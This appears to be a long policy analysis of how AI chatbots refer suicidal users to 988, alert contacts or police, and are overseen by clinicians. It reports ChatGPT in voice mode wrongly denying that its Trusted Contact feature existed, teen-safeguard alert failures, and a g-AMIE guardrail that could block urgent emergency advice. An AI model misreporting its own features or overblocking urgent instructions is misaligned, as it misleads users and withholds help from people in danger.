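In April 2026, Patel, Liu and Jena published a research letter in the medical journal JAMA that looked at deaths instead of distress, which AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes. They fitted a model to American death records from January 1999 until 988 launched in July 2022, predicting each month's suicides from earlier months and the time of year. They then projected the model to December 2024 to estimate how many suicides there would have been without 988.

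The model predicted 39,901 suicides among people aged 15 to 34, with a 95% confidence interval of 38,924 to 40,878. The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer. Suicides in this age group were 18.2% below the prediction in the ten states where answered calls rose most, and 10.6% below it in the ten states where they rose least.

Patel and colleagues checked their result against people over 65, who use 988 less, and found suicides 4.5% below the prediction. Deaths from cancer, which a crisis line shouldn't affect, did not change significantly. England, which had no comparable launch in those years, saw no similar fall in suicides among young people.

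This is the best evidence that 988 saves lives, but it is only an association. The 4,372 is the difference between an actual count and a forecast, so it includes the effect of anything else that lowered suicides after mid-2022. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that between 2022 and the latest survey of state agencies, the number of people seen by mobile crisis teams rose by 40% and the number seen by crisis stabilisation centres more than doubled. The economy and public attitudes to mental health may also have mattered, and states that promoted 988 heavily may have done more to prevent suicide in other ways.

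The comparison between states suggests that answered calls explain only part of the fall in suicides. Calls rose by 146% in the high-uptake states and by 24% in the low-uptake states. If suicides had fallen in proportion to the rise in calls, they would have fallen by about 3% in the low-uptake states, but they fell by 10.6%. A straight line through the two groups implies a fall of about 9% in a state where calls did not rise. Two points are too few to establish a trend, and 988 could also have helped through texts, chats or better training. Even so, it would be a mistake to divide the 4,372 by the number of extra calls and assume that each new caller an assistant sends will bring the same benefit.

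### Staff and answer rates

The Lifeline now answers most of the people who contact it. In September 2025, counsellors answered about 90% of calls, up from 83% in July 2022, and the monthly average wait for a call has never exceeded 39 seconds. The Lifeline answers texts and chats less consistently. Between July 2022 and September 2025, the monthly answer rate ranged from 82% to 100% for texts and from 70% to 99% for chats. The average wait for a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes.

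The share of calls answered varies widely between states, and in September 2025 it ranged from 57% to 100%. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Toro Ruilowa, Chea and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11% of callers in Nevada hung up before anyone answered. Healthbeat's *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?* (2026) describes a sharp deterioration in Georgia. By May 2026, 26 states were answering at least 90% of their calls without using the backup centres, but the District of Columbia answered only 62%.

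The connection rate, meaning the share of referred people who reach a counsellor, is lower than the answer rate because some people never make contact. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. If one in five people referred by an assistant contacted the line and counsellors answered 90% of them, the connection rate would be 18%. That is too low in the invented example used earlier for the deferral rule, where a referral is worthwhile at a connection rate of 56% if the assistant then stops, or 20% if it stays in the conversation.

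*Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, to which leaders of 159 of the 206 centres replied. Of the 144 who answered the question about ideal staffing, 102 (71%) said their centre was understaffed. Centres had a mean of nine counsellors on a typical shift, but seven centres had 50 or more, so most had fewer than nine. Leaders decided for themselves what counted as fully staffed, and they have a reason to ask for more money, but the survey still gives little sign of a large reserve of idle counsellors.

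In the survey, 83% of centres also answered at least one other line, such as a local mental health line or 211, which helps people find food and housing. At those centres, 988 accounted for less than half of all contacts on average.

### Who pays

The federal government has requested $534.6 million for 988 in fiscal 2027, when it expects 11 million contacts (Shastri, 2026, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*). That is $48.60 per contact. The full cost is higher because states pay for much of the local service. SAMHSA has awarded the non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health $255 million to run the network for another five years (Open Minds, *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health*).

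State funding is less secure. Twelve states have passed laws to fund 988 through a monthly fee on phone lines, often less than 45 cents, similar to the fee that pays for 911. As of March 2026, only about half of states had set aside any money for their local 988 services. In the RAND survey, 89% of leaders said it was difficult to get money to hire staff.

A specialised service can also disappear at short notice. The 988 line for LGBTQ young people took about 10% of all contacts until July 2025, when SAMHSA closed it, saying the money had run out. An assistant that told a gay teenager to "press 3" that August would have sent him to an option that no longer existed. KFF's *988's LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) reports that the service is back and its use has recovered quickly.

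### How many AI users could 988 take?

People contacted 988 about 6.5 million times in 2024, or 125,000 times a week. *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher total of 8.05 million because it includes contacts that went on to the Veterans Crisis Line. Since late 2025, volume has often been close to 700,000 contacts a month, or about 160,000 a week.

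The number of assistant users who might join them is much less certain. The estimate below rests on five assumptions:

- ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and other assistants have none.
- 15% of those users, or 180 million people, are in the United States. This share is a guess.
- OpenAI's estimate from 2025, that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, still holds and applies to Americans.
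- Each person who contacts 988 does so once a week.
- None of them would have contacted 988 without the assistant.

This gives 270,000 people a week, which is plausible but not small. GAO cites survey estimates that 5.7 million American adults and adolescents planned or attempted suicide in 2024. If they account for all the flagged users, each would be flagged in two or three weeks of the year on average.

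The table shows the extra load if 5%, 20% or 50% of the 270,000 made contact. The last column uses the federal figure of $48.60 per contact.

| Share who contact 988 | Extra contacts per week | Increase over 2024 | Increase over recent volume | Federal cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13,500 | 11% | 8% | $34 million |
| 20% | 54,000 | 43% | 33% | $136 million |
| 50% | 135,000 | 108% | 84% | $341 million |

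Every figure in the table is proportional to the assumed share of users who are American, so if that share is 30% instead of 15%, they all double. The 50% row looks unlikely on current evidence. In the Dutch trial of matched messages, only about a third of the people who finished clicked through to the helpline, and in the small American study of repeated prompts, nobody reported using a crisis service.

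The increase in the 5% row should be manageable, since 988's volume grew by 15% in the year to March 2026 without any such help from AI companies. The increase in the 20% row equals about two years of growth at that rate, which the network could probably absorb if it had two years to prepare.

Counting contacts understates the load, though, because people who are already typing to an assistant may prefer to text. The average 988 conversation lasts 14 minutes by phone, 30 by chat and 53 by text. With the usual mix, 125,000 contacts take about 49,000 hours of conversation. If the 54,000 extra people in the 20% row all texted, contacts would rise by 43%, but conversation time would nearly double, adding almost 48,000 hours. Staff time would rise by less, because some counsellors handle more than one text conversation at once.

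In June and July 2024, advertising and technical improvements brought the network a sudden surge of texts and chats. Answer rates fell and waits grew longer. A company that switched on live transfer for all its American users at once could cause a similar surge.

### Sending fewer people, or sending them elsewhere

One way to limit the load is graded referral, in which the assistant recommends 988 to people with a plan or intent and something less urgent to others. This would keep many people from adding to the numbers in the table, but it wouldn't reduce those numbers, which already cover only people with explicit signs of planning or intent. A detector with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 1.8 million of the 180 million American users every week. If the assistant sent all of them to 988 and 5% contacted it, they would add 90,000 contacts a week, more than in the table's 20% row.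 When grading, the assistant will sometimes misjudge a person who is in danger, so anyone it directs elsewhere should still see how to reach 988.

Sending people who are lonely or worried about rent to a non-emergency line such as 211 may not free any 988 counsellors, because many of these lines use the same staff. Of the 132 centres in the RAND survey that also answered other lines, only 12 had counsellors who took nothing but 988 contacts on a given shift. Using centres outside the 988 network would help more. As of 2024, only about 200 of the country's 573 hotline call centres belonged to the network, but an assistant would need to know which of the others were open and had staff available.

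Peer support costs less than trained counsellors but has its own risks. The Dutch helpline 113 ran a moderated forum where suicidal people could write to one another. In a survey of 106 users, 35% said they felt better after using it and 12% felt worse. Another 12% had visited to look for suicide methods.

Scheduled callbacks for people in no immediate danger would spread the work over the day and leave night counsellors free for urgent calls. A callback takes as much of a counsellor's time as any other call, and more if the person doesn't pick up the first time, but a centre can plan for it. The assistant could also remind the person beforehand and help them decide what to say.

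### Asking AI companies to pay

Expanding crisis lines requires money, and AI companies are an obvious source if they send the extra callers. Google has made the clearest commitment, $30 million for crisis helplines around the world, which Bell and Richardson announced in April 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Google builds crisis support tools into Gemini AI* adds that Google is giving $4 million to ReflexAI, which makes training tools for people who answer crisis lines. At $48.60 per contact, $30 million would pay for about 617,000 contacts, or five weeks of 988's 2024 volume, and Google intends the money for lines in many countries.

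OpenAI works with ThroughLine to show ChatGPT users helplines for their own country, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*. This makes the right line easier to find but does not by itself add counsellors. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic pays any of the lines their assistants refer people to.

A company could pay a flat fee based on its number of users, much like the phone fee for 988. If it paid for each person it referred instead, it would save money by referring fewer people. To cover the $136 million in the 20% row, a company with 180 million American users would need to pay about six cents per user per month, which is small compared with the 45 cents that some states charge for a phone line. The money should go through a public body or an independent fund, because a crisis line that relied on one AI company might hesitate to criticise that company's product.

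Even with enough money, the lines would need time to recruit counsellors and let them gain experience. About 80% of leaders in the RAND survey found it difficult to recruit staff, and about as many found it difficult to keep them. Experience also seems to affect results. In the Quebec study, suicidal urgency rose during 12.2% of calls with counsellors who had less than 140 hours of phone experience, compared with 5.4% of calls with more experienced counsellors. A centre that doubled its staff in a month could therefore answer more calls but might help each caller less.

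AI companies could make this easier by warning the lines in advance. When 988 prepared to route calls by location, its administrator estimated how each state's call volume would change and met officials from the states that expected the largest increases. An AI company could share a similar forecast before it launches live transfer, start with a few states that have spare capacity, and pause if waiting times there rise.

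## Alerting relatives, reviewers and emergency services

Crisis lines help only people who contact them, and many people in danger never do. The company behind an assistant can address this by sending a third-party alert to a relative, a friend or the police. The user doesn't have to call anyone but gives up some control over who knows about the danger.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began to roll out Trusted Contact to adult ChatGPT users on 7 May 2026. Its launch post and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe six steps:

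1. The user opens the settings and names one adult, giving an email address and preferably a phone number too.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, the user can choose someone else.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT displays a notice that it may alert the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact himself and suggests ways to begin.
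5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the situation may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app.

In its message, OpenAI names the user, tells the contact that he discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious concern, and asks the contact to check in. It links to advice on difficult conversations but includes nothing from the chat. If the man at 3 a.m. had named his brother as his contact, the brother would not learn that the man had worked out a method that night. OpenAI leaves out the details to protect privacy, and more people will probably enrol as a result. But adding "he may be in danger tonight" would reveal little more and would help the brother decide whether to drive over now or ring in the morning.

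The user sees the notice before any reviewer sees the conversation, and OpenAI promises no review or alert without a notice. The notice gives the user a chance to ring his brother first, but it also warns someone who doesn't want to be interrupted.

An hour is fast by research standards. In the *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, which covers studies that track suicidal people through their phones, 94% of experts agreed that a team should respond to a sign of imminent risk within 24 hours, and 72% agreed on 12 hours. But OpenAI's hour covers only the review, and at 4 a.m. the brother is probably asleep. OpenAI says Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. It allows only one contact per account and describes no further step if that person doesn't respond.

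Meeting the target also depends on the number of reviews. Suppose 1.8 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI's 2025 estimate implies, and 5% of them have a contact. If each of those users needed one five-minute review, the 90,000 reviews a week would take about 190 full-time staff, not counting false alarms. Since OpenAI calls the team small, either few of these users have enrolled or the software flags only the most serious conversations.

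Enrolment in Trusted Contact may be low. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out how users learn about the feature. She used ChatGPT but had never seen it mentioned, and neither had her editor. A colleague opened a new account and saw no mention of it during sign-up. When they asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that they might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee insisted. OpenAI told her that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode, and reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

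OpenAI also told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. That is late, because the person must then choose a contact and wait for them to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. In focus groups run by the non-profit Now Matters Now, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts similarly wanted to choose someone while they were thinking clearly.

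### Sophie Rottenberg

The case for alerts is easiest to see in the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and in late 2024 she told them she was depressed. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist had not known she was suicidal. Months later, the friend looked through her laptop and found a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages with ChatGPT, which she had used as a therapist called Harry.

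According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line to the daughter of journalist Laura Reiley, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

Several people would have acted if they had known what was in that conversation. Her therapist could have asked whether she had a suicide plan and worked through a safety plan with her. An alert would have given them the chance to help, though we can't know whether that would have saved her.

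It is less clear that Trusted Contact would have produced an alert. Rottenberg would have had to name someone, and she had hidden her suicidal thoughts from everyone she was likely to name. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. She wasn't sure a bot could help them overcome that belief. A few months earlier, though, Rottenberg might have named her friend if ChatGPT had asked for a contact as routinely as a doctor's office does. An alert that needed no consent could have reached her parents, but she might not have confided in ChatGPT either if she had known about it.

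### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts for teenagers first. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that if software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the parent may receive an email, a text or a push notification. Parents can't read the conversations. They get only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

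The main difference from Trusted Contact is who receives the alert. An adult can choose a sister over a husband, while a teenager's alert goes to the parent who linked the accounts. That parent is usually the right person to alert, but not if the teenager is writing about violence at home or is afraid to come out as gay. Letting teenagers add a second adult, such as an aunt, would help in some of these cases.

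The alerts don't always work. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of such failures. That month, the child safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after it failed tests in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). An alert can fail because the software misses the danger, a reviewer dismisses it or the message arrives too late. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these happened, so OpenAI should publish how many conversations its software flags, how many alerts it sends and how long they take.

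### When companies contact the police

OpenAI has different rules for users who may hurt other people. Software flags the conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the most worrying cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

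OpenAI has treated suicide differently. In *Helping people when they need it most*, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Its April 2026 account of police referrals also covers only danger to others. But OpenAI (2026) may disclose a user's data under its policy on government requests if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. That could include the user, so if the man at 3 a.m. went missing, the police could ask OpenAI for help finding him.

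OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about 15 a week from a service with more than a billion weekly users, so the threshold for referral is probably high. But Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. Outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is too high without knowing how many cases the reviewers rejected or what the police found. OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027.

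Anthropic also reports some users. A Florida woman faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, counts two referrals within six weeks and criticises Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for making them. The other referral involved a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive.

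No AI company seems to have publicly described a case in which it sent police to a suicidal user on its own initiative. Google's hotline panel in Gemini leaves it to the user to make contact. Reporting violent users to police could still affect suicidal users, who may not know that the rules differ. When OpenAI disclosed its police referrals in a post, many people were furious, as Al-Sibai reported for Futurism, although the post exempted self-harm cases.

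### How crisis lines use active rescue

Crisis lines have far more experience of sending help to suicidal people. The *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2023) tells counsellors to involve the person in securing their own safety and to use the least invasive step that will work. They may send emergency services without the person's agreement only as a last resort.

Crisis Now's *Crisis Line Imminent Risk Data* (2025) pools several sources covering 5.3 million calls. Counsellors sent emergency services in 1.87% of them, and many of those callers had agreed to it. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from the organisation that runs 988, gives the best breakdown. In its largest sample, of nearly 2 million calls, about 0.8% led to a confirmed active rescue. Crews could not find the person in roughly one in seven of all dispatches.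 An AI company would probably fail to find people more often, since it may not have an address.

Rates also vary widely around the 2% average. In an older sample of four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. *Analysis of veterans crisis line data* (Britton, Bohnert and colleagues, 2023) found that the Veterans Crisis Line did so in 4.0% of 1.4 million contacts in 2019 and 2020. Some services may receive more dangerous calls, but Drapeau also calls for a clearer definition of imminent risk so that counsellors apply it more consistently. CBS News noted that Drapeau's data came from only a fraction of the centres.

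The best evidence on callers in the greatest danger comes from *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016). In 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after every call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk, 491 calls in all. Some calls count towards more than one outcome in the table.

| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
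| Caller agreed to at least one step to stay safe | 76.4% |
| Caller acted at once to reduce the risk, for example by making a safety plan | 43.6% |
| Caller agreed to involve someone else to keep them safe | 25.5% |
| Caller agreed to emergency services | 19.1% |
| Counsellor sent emergency services without agreement | 24.6% |
| Risk fell enough that emergency services were unnecessary | 39.1% |

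The counsellors judged their own calls, and the study didn't follow the callers afterwards, so some of the 39.1% may still have been in danger. Even so, the result is a strong argument against sending police based on a chat transcript. A counsellor can ask questions, calm the caller and find out whether they are alone, but a reviewer at an AI company who only reads the conversation can't. If AI companies ever start sending emergency services to suicidal users, they should have a live counsellor try to talk to the person first.

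Acting too late is also a danger. Gould and colleagues cite an earlier study of 33 calls made during a suicide attempt. Counsellors were known to have sent help in only six, and eight callers changed their minds. The Lifeline wrote its policy on imminent risk partly in response. Counsellors sent help much more often in the 2012 data. Of 99 callers who had already begun an attempt, 47.5% had emergency services sent without their agreement, and another 30.3% agreed to them.

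In *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, helpline staff said they could inform emergency services that a young person was in danger only if that person had shared their details. Some were uneasy about calling the police. If a young person refused, staff had to stay calm and keep supporting them.

Relatives who receive an alert can call 988 themselves. In *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues examined 172 calls about someone else at imminent risk, mostly a relative or friend. Drapeau reports that emergency services became involved in 58% of these cases, compared with about 43% of the 491 calls made by the person at risk. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a counsellor can't calm someone who isn't on the line. A friendly message from ChatGPT to the man's brother could therefore still lead to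 police going to the man's home.

### What happens after a rescue

Britton, Bohnert and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Health Care Use After Initiation of Emergency Dispatches*, linked the medical records of 217,541 veterans to their contacts with the crisis line. In the month after the line sent them emergency services, 86% of veterans who already used the government's mental health care received some, as did 62% of those who didn't. Both groups were more likely to be hospitalised for psychiatric care than similar veterans who weren't sent emergency services. The study adjusted for differences between veterans who were and weren't sent help, but counsellors send it to people in the most danger, who are more likely to need a hospital anyway. The study measured use of care, so it can't show whether sending emergency services prevented deaths.

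Veterans had mixed feelings about emergency dispatches. *Ambivalence About Receiving an Emergency Dispatch Following Crisis Line Contact* (2025) draws on interviews with 40 who had received one. They said the crisis line had helped them cope and connected them with care, which may have saved their lives. But they described the police as hostile, and said the experience may have stopped them from contacting the line again. The study could not include anyone who died, and people with the worst experiences may have declined to take part.

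A police visit can also be dangerous. In *Reconsidering calling 911*, a clinician describes warning families that police may shoot and kill the person they have come to help, and discussing alternatives such as care at home.

Canada's National Overdose Response Service, a phone line for people using drugs, can send either an ambulance or someone the caller has designated. *Characteristics and Risk of Adverse Mental Health Events* describes 28 mental health emergencies on the line between December 2020 and April 2023. Ten needed someone to go to the caller, and staff handled the other 18 by talking. One man was having a panic attack after using crack, feared an overdose and refused an ambulance. The operator took his name, address and medications in case they were needed, then talked to him until he felt safe. Few suicidal crises are like this, but the example shows that an operator can still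 help a caller who refuses an ambulance.

### Do alerts make people say less?

The main argument against alerts is that people will stop disclosing suicidal thoughts if doing so triggers action. Good evidence shows that many people fear the consequences of calling a crisis line. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults cited by Drapeau, 41% worried that using the 988 line would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail.

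These fears vary by age. Aubel, Lund and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,531 Californian adults for *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*. Younger adults were more likely than older ones to have heard of 988 but less inclined to use it, possibly because they know more about the risks. Aubel and colleagues cite another survey in which people aged 13 to 34 worried more than older people about police, hospitals and costs, but worried even more about opening up to a stranger.

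They also asked 250 of the Californians what would matter in deciding whether to contact 988. Of these, 71% said it was very important that mental health professionals would come if someone was at imminent risk, and 62% said it was very important to know that the person would not go to jail. People may therefore object less to a visit than to the police making it. But the question also covered calls about friends and relatives, and people may accept more intrusion for others than for themselves.

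None of this measures what people tell an AI. The closest evidence is the man who told Siddals and colleagues that he avoided certain topics after a chatbot flagged his message, and he was one person. But it is possible to work out how large the effect would have to be. Let *b* be the average benefit of an alert to someone who still discloses, *c* the benefit of the supportive conversation that a silent person loses, and *s* the share of people who go silent because of alerts. Alerts then do more good than harm if

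(1 − *s*)*b* > *sc*, or equivalently *s* < *b* / (*b* + *c*)

If an alert is worth twice as much as the conversation, alerts are worthwhile unless more than two-thirds of people go silent. If an alert is worth only a fifth as much, because most contacts are asleep or don't know what to do, the limit falls to about 17%. Both ratios are invented. The formula also leaves out false alarms. It assumes everyone is equally at risk, so it would be too favourable to alerts if the people in most danger were the first to go silent.

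Making alerts optional keeps *s* low, because people who hate the idea don't enrol. But alerts then miss many people who have told no one else. OpenAI could measure the effect by randomly choosing which new users see an invitation to Trusted Contact at sign-up, then comparing how often the two groups mention suicide.

### Choosing who consents, who decides and what to share

Another design lets the user correct a mistaken flag before anyone else finds out. *Psychological distress over time among adolescent Soluna users*, a study of a mental health app for young people, followed up on survey answers that suggested self-harm or suicidal thoughts. These participants immediately saw a list of crisis services. Within 24 hours, a trained researcher texted them that they would get a call in an hour unless they replied that the flag was an error. If nobody picked up, the researcher left a voicemail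 that didn't reveal the reason for the call.

A day's delay is too long for the man at 3 a.m., and someone in danger can falsely claim that a flag is wrong. But the person making the judgement talks to the user first, which OpenAI's reviewers don't do.

| Design | User's consent | Who judges the danger | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | In advance, with a notice before review | Software, then reviewers who read the chat | That suicide came up in a worrying way |
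| Parental alert | None at the time of the alert | Software, then reviewers | What the parent needs to keep the teenager safe |
| OpenAI's police referral for danger to others | None | Software, reviewers, then a deeper investigation | Not specified in OpenAI's account |
| Soluna study's call | A chance to object first | A trained researcher who speaks to the user | Nothing before the call |
| 988 dispatch with agreement | At the time | A counsellor talking to the caller | Where the caller is and why they need help |
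| 988 active rescue | None | A counsellor, after trying other steps | Where the caller is and why they need help |

Alerts to friends and relatives are best based on consent given in advance, because someone in crisis may refuse help he would have wanted a month earlier. When the user enrols, ChatGPT could also ask him to decide whether an alert may mention immediate danger, whether the contact may have his address, and who should get the message if the first person doesn't respond. The man at 3 a.m. might have chosen his brother first and a neighbour with a spare key second.

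## Clinicians who watch, approve or take over an AI consultation

A health service can have a clinician oversee the AI's conversation with a patient, rather than use an alert to pass the case to someone outside it. The clinician can watch the conversation live, check each message soon after the patient has read it, or approve the advice before the patient receives it. These arrangements differ in how much can go wrong before the clinician acts and in how many patients one clinician can cover.

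### A physician watching every conversation

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested live supervision of Google's AI, AMIE, at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before their visit. It asked about their symptoms, summarised what they told it and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor.

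A physician followed each chat on a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician's own camera and microphone were off. Seven physicians took turns, with instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- The patient might be about to harm themselves or someone else.
- The exchange with the AI was causing the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
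- The patient asked to stop.

When the chat ended, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

No physician had to stop a chat, but physicians stepped in three times: once to ask about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as a future one. The count of stops therefore understates what the supervisors contributed.

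A hundred conversations are also too few to show that stops are very rare. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in a hundred. At that rate, a service with 1,000 conversations a day would have 30 that needed a physician.

Brodeur and colleagues also excluded the patients most relevant to handoffs: people with mental health complaints, pregnant patients, and anyone the clinic's triage staff had judged to need emergency care. The man at 3 a.m. would not have been eligible. AMIE sent nobody to an emergency department, so the study can't show whether it would recognise a patient who needed to go.

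Exclusions like these are hard to enforce. Of the 114 people who began the process, two wanted to discuss something other than the reason on their chart, one a pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. A clinic that bars its AI from discussing mental health will still have some patients who bring it up, and it needs a plan for them.

The patients knew that a physician was on the call, which may also have affected the results. It probably discouraged them from testing the AI with odd requests, and it could have made some of them less open.

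AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Physicians who didn't know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and management plans about as highly as those of the clinic's own staff, but found its plans less practical and less cost-effective. The staff had an advantage, since they could examine the patient and read the medical record.

The next handoff, to the treating clinician, was weaker. The supervising physician had followed the whole conversation but was no longer involved by the time of the appointment. A different clinician always saw the patient and had to rely on a transcript and summary that research staff sent by email. In 16 of the 60 surveys that treating clinicians completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to read either.

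Brodeur and colleagues say continuous supervision takes many resources but may be a gold standard for safety. It suits an early trial but saves no physician time. Screen sharing also required a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded patients who had only a phone.

### Checking messages soon after the patient reads them

The French health insurer Alan has a chat service where members can ask doctors questions. In 2024 it added an AI agent called Mo, which lets one doctor cover several conversations. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. Patients choose whether to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. If they choose Mo, a general practitioner (GP) must rate each of its messages within 15 minutes. The GP can stop Mo at any point, and Mo never resumes once stopped. To hide a bad message, the GP has to take over the conversation. After every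 conversation, the GP reads the whole exchange and writes to the patient to confirm or add to the advice. In an emergency, the GP can contact the patient directly because Alan has their contact details.

Over three weeks, members started 1,566 conversations during Mo's hours. Mo's filter ruled out 640 (41%) because they involved insurance and administrative matters or signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo to a random half of the rest; 340 people accepted and 298 finished the conversation. Mo sent 1,265 messages, of which the GPs rated 45 as poor and hid three. They rated 95% of the conversations as good or excellent and none as dangerous overall, though one contained potentially dangerous inaccuracies. The GPs who rated the conversations had also supervised them, so the ratings aren't independent, and most of the researchers work for Alan.

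The 15-minute limit offers less protection than it seems to. Mo typically answered within seconds, patients replied in about a minute, and Mo sent roughly four messages per conversation, so a typical exchange could be over in five or six minutes, well before the GP had to look at the first message. The GPs may have been much faster than the rule required, but a service that relies on the limit alone is correcting advice that the patient has already read and may have acted on. This is tolerable for a question about a rash, and Alan sensibly switched Mo off for psychological emergencies. Mo also worked only from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m., and Alan's doctors from 7 a.m. to midnight, so neither was available between midnight and 7 a.m.

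Mental health chatbots can't exclude distress in the same way. Brodeur and colleagues report that during the trial of one such chatbot, Therabot, staff monitored all its responses and contacted users after an inappropriate reply or an immediate safety concern. They also group Therabot with Mo as systems that needed few interventions in real use. In a mental health service, though, those few interventions could occur in some of the most important conversations.

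Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, argue that asking clinicians to review everything fails at scale and may make care less safe. They draw on more than 350,000 conversations with an AI coach that Grow Therapy, an American therapy company, offers to clients between sessions. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 29,000 hours, or a year's work for 18 full-time clinicians. A large company could perhaps afford that, but keeping the reviewers alert would be harder. If they hid messages as often as Alan's GPs hid Mo's, they would read about 420 acceptable messages for every one that needed hiding.

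Grow Therapy uses three layers of oversight instead. It designs the coach to prevent problems, monitors conversations in real time, and has clinicians continually evaluate the coach's performance to improve it. Three of the five authors work for the company, which has an interest in needing fewer reviewers. The clients already have a therapist, so the company has someone to pass a worrying case to.

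### How g-AMIE separates the interview from the advice

Mo and Therabot both depend on a clinician being free during the conversation or very soon after it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tried to remove that dependence with asynchronous sign-off. Their version of AMIE, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, interviews the patient but gives no individual advice until a physician has approved it. It has four parts:

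1. The dialogue agent conducts the interview. It takes a general history, asks questions that help to decide between the likeliest diagnoses, then summarises the patient's answers and invites corrections.
2. The guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual medical advice, the agent rewrites it, with up to three attempts.
3. The note writer produces a summary in a format that doctors already use, with separate sections for the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
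4. The clinician screen shows the transcript, the note and the draft message together. The physician can edit the note and the draft, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Vedadi and colleagues use "individual medical advice" to mean any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient, including tests and referrals. Taken literally, that includes telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, or telling the man at 3 a.m. to ring 988 now. A guardrail that reliably blocks advice could therefore block the instruction a patient needs in an emergency, so a real service would need to exempt urgent directions from the rule.

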